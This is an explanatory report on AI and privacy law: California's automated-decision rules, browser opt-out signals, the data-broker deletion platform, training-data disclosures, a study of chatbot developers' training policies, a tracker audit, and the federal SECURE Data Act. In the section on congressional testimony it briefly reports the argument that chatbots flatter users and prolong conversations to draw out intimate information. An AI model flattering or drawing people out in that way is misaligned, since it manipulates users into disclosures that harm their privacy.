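California's automated decision rules would apply to a large retailer in the state that, in February 2027, used software to score every job applicant's résumé and reject the lower half without anyone reviewing the rejections. Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists hiring among the significant decisions the rules cover, along with lending, housing, education and health care.

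The retailer must give her a notice when or before it collects her information for the software. According to Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, the notice must include the purpose of the software, the kinds of personal information that affect its output, and how the retailer uses that output to decide. It must also explain how she can exercise her rights. Afterwards, she can ask what role the output played in her case.

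In principle she can opt out, and the retailer must offer at least two ways to do so, according to the National Law Review. If she opts out before the software has processed her application, section 7221(m) of the rules forbids the retailer from using the software on her information. Someone would then have to assess her using whatever alternative process the retailer has described.

In practice she may never get that choice. The National Law Review describes two exceptions that fit her case. The retailer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if she can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer itself judges whether it meets those conditions, at least until a regulator or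 court reviews the matter.

If a trained recruiter reads each score together with the résumé and can overrule it, the retailer doesn't owe the applicant notice, an opt-out or an explanation under these rules. That might be a good outcome, since the agency presumably wanted more human review. But people who see a score before they read a résumé may defer to it, and a rejected applicant would not know that a score existed.

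King and Meinhardt's worry that opting out could leave people with something worse applies here too. The applicant would have to guess whether the software or the retailer's human recruiters are fairer, because the notice doesn't show how often either wrongly rejects good candidates.

### Browser signals and Permission Slip

King is more hopeful about opt-outs that software can exercise for people. With Global Privacy Control, a browser automatically sends each website a signal not to sell or share the user's data. California treats this signal as a valid opt-out under the CCPA. King and Meinhardt called it an example of the direction policy must take, because the browser repeats the user's single choice at every site.

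They also listed the signal's limits. It covers only the sale of data and its use for targeted advertising, nobody has to turn it on by default, and it works only in some browsers. They wrote that the CCPA lets companies ignore the signal if they offer other ways to opt out. Under the agency's regulations, however, companies that sell or share data must honor the signal even if they offer other ways to opt out. Tractor Supply's failure to honor it was part of the agency's case against the company.

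The white paper recommended that policymakers require browser developers to adopt the opt-out signal. California did so in October 2025, when Newsom signed AB 566. From January 1, 2027, browser developers must include an easily found setting that sends the signal. Chrome and Safari, the two most popular browsers, had no such built-in setting when the law passed, so the law could bring the signal to many people who would never have installed an extension. It does not cover phone apps or require browsers to turn the signal on by default. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also applied to mobile operating systems.

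Permission Slip, the Consumer Reports app, uses a different part of the CCPA, which lets people appoint an agent to make requests for them. The user picks companies from a list, and the app contacts them. Prighter's *Requests to Opt-out of Sale/Sharing* reproduces the agency's rule that a business may refuse an agent who cannot show the consumer's signed permission. A browser signal doesn't require signed permission, but it can't ask companies to delete data, as the app can.

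King and Meinhardt saw initial promise in both tools but considered them piecemeal, because the tools only automate rights that people already have. Neither tool can opt people out of a use that the law doesn't let them refuse, so neither stops a chatbot developer from training on its own users' conversations.

### One request to every data broker

Data brokers are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California's Delete Act of 2023 required the agency to build a website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where a resident can ask every registered broker at once to delete her data. DROP opened to the public in January 2026. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and act on them.

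King and Saade (2026) cite California's platform for deleting personal data held by brokers as an example of the automated, scalable methods that people need. They argue that as more Californians remove their data from brokers, companies have fewer ways to trade it without people's knowledge. Their issue brief, *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, concerns the large general-purpose models on which chatbots and many other products run. Tiffany Saade works on AI security at Cisco.

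The platform reduces the burden of privacy self-management more than earlier tools did, because people do not need to know which brokers hold their data. It is still an opt-out, since people have to hear about it and use it.

The platform's effect on AI training is probably small. King and Saade acknowledge that brokered data may not currently be a main source of training data. They say that many model developers use it to add to what they already know about their users, build profiles and target ads. That use could matter more as chatbot companies move into advertising. The platform does not affect data that a developer collects from its own users, and brokers can keep information that the law treats as publicly available.

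### Training-data reports under AB 2013

California also passed a law on training data, AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes personal information.

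This resembles the training-data records King and Meinhardt had proposed, but like the EU's summary, it does not have to show whose personal information a developer used or whether those people consented.

King and Saade wrote that the law had so far led developers to post short, vague reports that may technically comply but are "hardly actionable", and they linked to those of OpenAI and Amazon. They also criticized the law for having no specific enforcement provisions. Citing other researchers, they argued that disclosure rules must be highly specific, include clear enforcement, and aim to change how developers collect data. They would require developers to disclose the sources of all their training data, including data from users' interactions with AI products.

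Weak enforcement explains only part of the vagueness. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary", so a developer that writes one complies. The attorney general could probably sue a company that posted nothing, using California's general unfair business practices law, but would struggle against one that posted three vague paragraphs. A stricter penalty would not fix that unless the legislature also specified how much detail to include.

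Requiring more detailed disclosure would meet more resistance. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that even the existing law, AB 2013, forces it to give up trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. King and Saade accept that trade secrets and technical feasibility are legitimate concerns, and the disclosure they want would give a company like xAI a stronger trade-secret argument than AB 2013 does.

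## Chatbot conversations and the case put to Congress, 2025 and 2026

AI developers say they have already scraped most of the English text they can get from the web, which makes their own users' conversations more valuable as training data. In 2025 King and colleagues examined what developers' policies allow them to do with chat data, meaning what people type, say or upload to a chatbot and its replies. King presented the results to Congress that November.

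### What six developers' policies allow

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the CCPA, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. The policies date from May 2025, apart from one later change by Anthropic.

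The researchers concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had used chats only from people who opted in, but in August 2025 it announced a switch to opt-out. The evidence on Amazon is thin because its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot, under which Amazon may keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models".

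| Developer | Can users opt out of training? | How long it keeps chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Some indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes | Five years, or 30 days after an opt-out | No accounts |
| Google | Unclear | 18 months by default; three years if a person reviewed the chat | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
| Meta | No clear route | No stated limit | Probably trains on teenagers' chats |
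| Microsoft | Yes | Not indefinitely | Does not train on their chats |
| OpenAI | Yes | Some indefinitely | Probably trains on teenagers' chats |

Two entries are unclear because the study's text and its summary table disagree about Google's opt-out and about whether Amazon lets teenagers open accounts. The retention column also leaves out that all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

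Developers typically don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer opts in, so they are able to run an opt-in system. For consumers, the training setting is on by default. OpenAI labels it "Improve the model for everyone", wording that King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

A privacy policy describes what a company reserves the right to do, which may differ from what it does. Only Microsoft stated in its policies that it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Other companies may do the same without disclosing it. Companies also revise these policies often, so some entries may be out of date.

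King and colleagues recommended a federal privacy law and opt-in training, with children never enrolled by default. They wanted developers to explain their use of data in standard, readable formats, because longer privacy policies would not help. Developers should also filter personal information out of chats and uploaded files by default, they argued, and build on existing privacy-preserving products. Apple, for instance, does not train its AI on user data, and people can run some models on their own computers without sending the developer any data.

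### Trackers on chatbot sites

For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) held test conversations on 42 chatbot sites between May 6 and May 20, 2026, and recorded the traffic leaving the browser. They found that 21 sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words.

Most of this came from ordinary analytics and advertising code. A chatbot site typically gives each conversation its own page and generates a title from what the user wrote. Tracking code from companies such as Google and Meta reads the titles of pages a visitor opens. The same code that might reveal a shopper's interest in running shoes can therefore reveal a chatbot user's illness or legal problem.

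Specialized chatbots for education, health and law were among the worst for leaking data. Eight of the 17 leaked conversation titles, and all eight also sent the user's email address to a tracker. Health chatbots passed on a test message about anxiety and trouble sleeping. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation's title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

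The large developers did better. Bekos and colleagues tested chatbots from five of the six companies in King's study, all but Amazon, and found leaks only from ChatGPT. It had sent conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, but OpenAI removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper. The researchers accepted every cookie prompt, so they can't say whether refusing would have helped, and they tested only from the eastern United States.

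An opt-in rule for training would not have stopped these leaks, because the tracking companies received the data for analytics and advertising. Existing law may offer more protection, because several of the leaking sites said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, and the FTC could treat breaking that promise as deception.

### Three requests to a House subcommittee

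On November 18, 2025, King testified in a personal capacity before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) argued that chatbots draw out unusually intimate information because they imitate human conversation, flatter their users and never end the exchange. She expected every developer to consider making money from this information through advertising. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged not to use chats to profile consumers. By March 2026, according to King and Saade, OpenAI was testing ads that use the conversation as context.

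She first asked for privacy and safety design rules, comparable to the standards for cars and food. These could include nudges toward healthier behavior and limits on how long and how often people chat. A time limit would not distinguish someone debugging software all afternoon from someone becoming delusional.

Second, she wanted less personal data used in training. Developers would need users' consent to train on their chats and would have to remove personal information first. By default, they should leave out entire conversations about sensitive subjects such as health. They would also have to disclose their data sources in detail and respond to requests to delete personal information from training data.

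Third, she asked Congress to make developers publish measurements of harm and to give vetted researchers more access to training data from chatbots. She offered California's SB 243 as a possible but imperfect model. That law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. King wanted Congress to go further, with standard reporting categories that include the harms users say they experienced. Referral counts are hard to interpret because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, or that the software offers a hotline whenever someone mentions feeling sad.

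Researcher access conflicts somewhat with her second request. Researchers can't study how a chatbot treats people in crisis if the developer has removed every such conversation, and letting researchers read the originals exposes intimate material to more people. Congress could resolve this by allowing a separate, tightly controlled archive for research, but the testimony does not discuss that option.

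### One health disclosure

Suppose a Californian tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has stopped taking her antidepressants and asks whether dizziness is normal. HIPAA does not apply. The CCPA treats health information as sensitive, but she has to act to protect it, for example by asking the developer to limit how it uses the information or to delete the conversation. If she never looks at the settings, the developer will probably be free to train on what she wrote. At some companies, a human reviewer may read it.

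Under King's proposals, the developer could not train on the conversation unless the user agreed. Even if she did, the developer would normally discard the whole exchange before training because it concerns her health. She could also have used a temporary chat, which every developer would have to offer.

Under those training rules, the developer could still store the conversation in her account, where police could request it, and might still use it to choose ads. Restricting those uses would require broader limits on how companies use personal data, which is one reason King repeatedly calls for a general privacy law.

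### Why deletion is hard

In their April 2026 issue brief, King and Saade discuss four ways to protect personal data in foundation models. They most emphasize keeping the data out of training, because removing it afterwards is difficult.

A model can memorize parts of its training data and later repeat them word for word. This is more likely with unusual data and with data the model sees late in training. Both tendencies are bad for privacy, because a home address may appear only a few times in a dataset, and companies usually fine-tune a model on their own private data at the end of training. King told Congress that researchers had so far demonstrated memorization with data scraped from the internet. The risk for chat data is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

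If the woman in the example asks for deletion after training, the developer can erase the transcript from its servers. But the transcript has already slightly altered the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can easily isolate her contribution. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but King and Saade cite research that found serious limitations in them. The only certain way to remove the data is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Even then, the new model might infer the same fact from other data.

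King and Saade think the FTC is unlikely to order a developer to delete a model over scraped personal data, since much of it is public. They think such an order is possible if a developer used chats in ways it did not specify when collecting them. Most of the large developers now mention training in their policies, which probably protects them against the simplest claim of this kind, that they trained on chats without disclosing it.

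### Transparency, design and blocked outputs

The second mechanism is transparency. King and Saade write that public discussion of AI transparency has been "dominated by questions of existential risk and model safety", and that the collection and use of data also deserves attention. Lawmakers have addressed the subject through California's AB 2013 and the EU's training-data summaries, but neither produces the detail King wants. Regulators would need that detail to check that developers had removed personal data.

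The third recommendation, privacy by design, means building privacy protection into the software and its interface. In summer 2025, reporters found that search engines had indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share, and many users of Meta's AI app mistakenly posted private chats to a public feed. Better design would have prevented both problems at little cost.

The technical measures include federated learning, which King and her co-signers had already suggested to the FTC, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that no one can easily identify an individual in the data. Models that use these techniques can still be vulnerable to attack and may become less accurate. King and Saade recommend them as extra protection.

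The last mechanism blocks personal information in a model's output. A filter can catch Social Security numbers fairly easily because they have a standard format. Conversations about someone's mental health have no such format, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless answers. King and Saade add that developers must keep the information they want to suppress. That is true of a filter for one person's phone number, but not of a filter for anything that looks like a phone number.

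### Foundation models and the GDPR

King and Saade also claim that the GDPR is "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build foundation models. The GDPR's principles of data minimization and purpose limitation require a company to know what it needs data for, but developers of general-purpose models collect enormous amounts of it for uses they can't fully specify.

The brief also acknowledges that EU regulators accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI models. Both statements could be true, because a company with a legal basis must still comply with the GDPR's other principles. But regulators would have had little reason to confirm the legal basis if they thought no foundation model could comply. Italy also let ChatGPT return after OpenAI made changes. It seems more accurate to say that the GDPR conflicts with indiscriminate scraping, and that regulators have yet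 to settle how much developers must change.

The claim is also in tension with what King and her co-signers told the FTC in 2022, when they cited Europe as evidence that companies could operate under both principles. They mostly had predictive models in mind, though, and a company can state the purpose of such a model in advance. If the principles did rule out foundation models, a US law based on them would either ban the products or go unenforced. King and Saade leave open whether the principles should stand or need rethinking.

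### The SECURE Data Act

King and Saade call a federal law with meaningful limits on data collection "a necessary foundation" and say bipartisan efforts to pass one are at an impasse. The previous attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, died in committee.

The main privacy bill of 2026 is the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, or SECURE Data Act. Representative John Joyce, who had chaired the hearing where King testified, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 21 with only Republican co-sponsors. King and Saade's brief, published the same month, does not discuss the bill.

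Like most state privacy laws, the bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. It would also require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. This resembles the opt-in rule King wants, but under section 11 nothing in the act restricts the use of personal data for internal research to "develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". Training a chatbot on its users' conversations fits that description well. A court might read the exception more narrowly, but a developer would have a good argument that it could train even on users' health conversations without their consent.

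The bill's data minimization rule has a similar weakness. It lets a company collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company that lists AI training as a purpose can collect data for training. At the June 3 hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, called this "notice and consent by a different name" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data*). King and her co-signers had warned the FTC about the same problem in 2022.

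California's privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, objected within a week. In *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to the committee's leaders, the agency points out that the bill doesn't limit how long companies keep data or require risk assessments. The bill's definition of sensitive data also leaves out the contents of people's communications, which the CCPA includes.

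The biggest dispute is over preemption, because the bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. CalPrivacy argues that this would eliminate California's DROP platform, which more than 280,000 people had used by April, and the duty to honor browser opt-out signals, which the bill would replace with a study. State attorneys general and privacy authorities asked Congress in a June letter, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

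Business groups want a single national standard. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance told the June hearing that 21 of the 22 state laws she counted share the same basic structure, but that at least 30 amendments have made them harder to follow. The similarity she described also weakens the case for a single standard, because similar laws are easier to comply with than unrelated ones. The better argument for the bill is that people in states without a privacy law would gain rights, but Congress could give them those rights without taking stronger ones away from Californians.

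The bill would not let individuals sue. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it, and they would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before bringing a case. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the subcommittee that states with laws of this type had also chosen not to allow private lawsuits. Such lawsuits can be costly for small businesses, but they reach conduct that regulators miss. Bekos and colleagues note that users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers like those in the audit. The bill would also repeal the federal video rental privacy law, which plaintiffs have used to sue websites with trackers.

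The bill would not cover some smaller companies. Its size thresholds are higher than those in most state laws, according to *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss. To be covered, a company would generally need to handle data on more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, unless it made much of its money by selling data. A small health or legal chatbot could fall below these thresholds, and if courts read the preemption clause broadly, state privacy law might not cover it either.

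LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB8413* (2026), still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.
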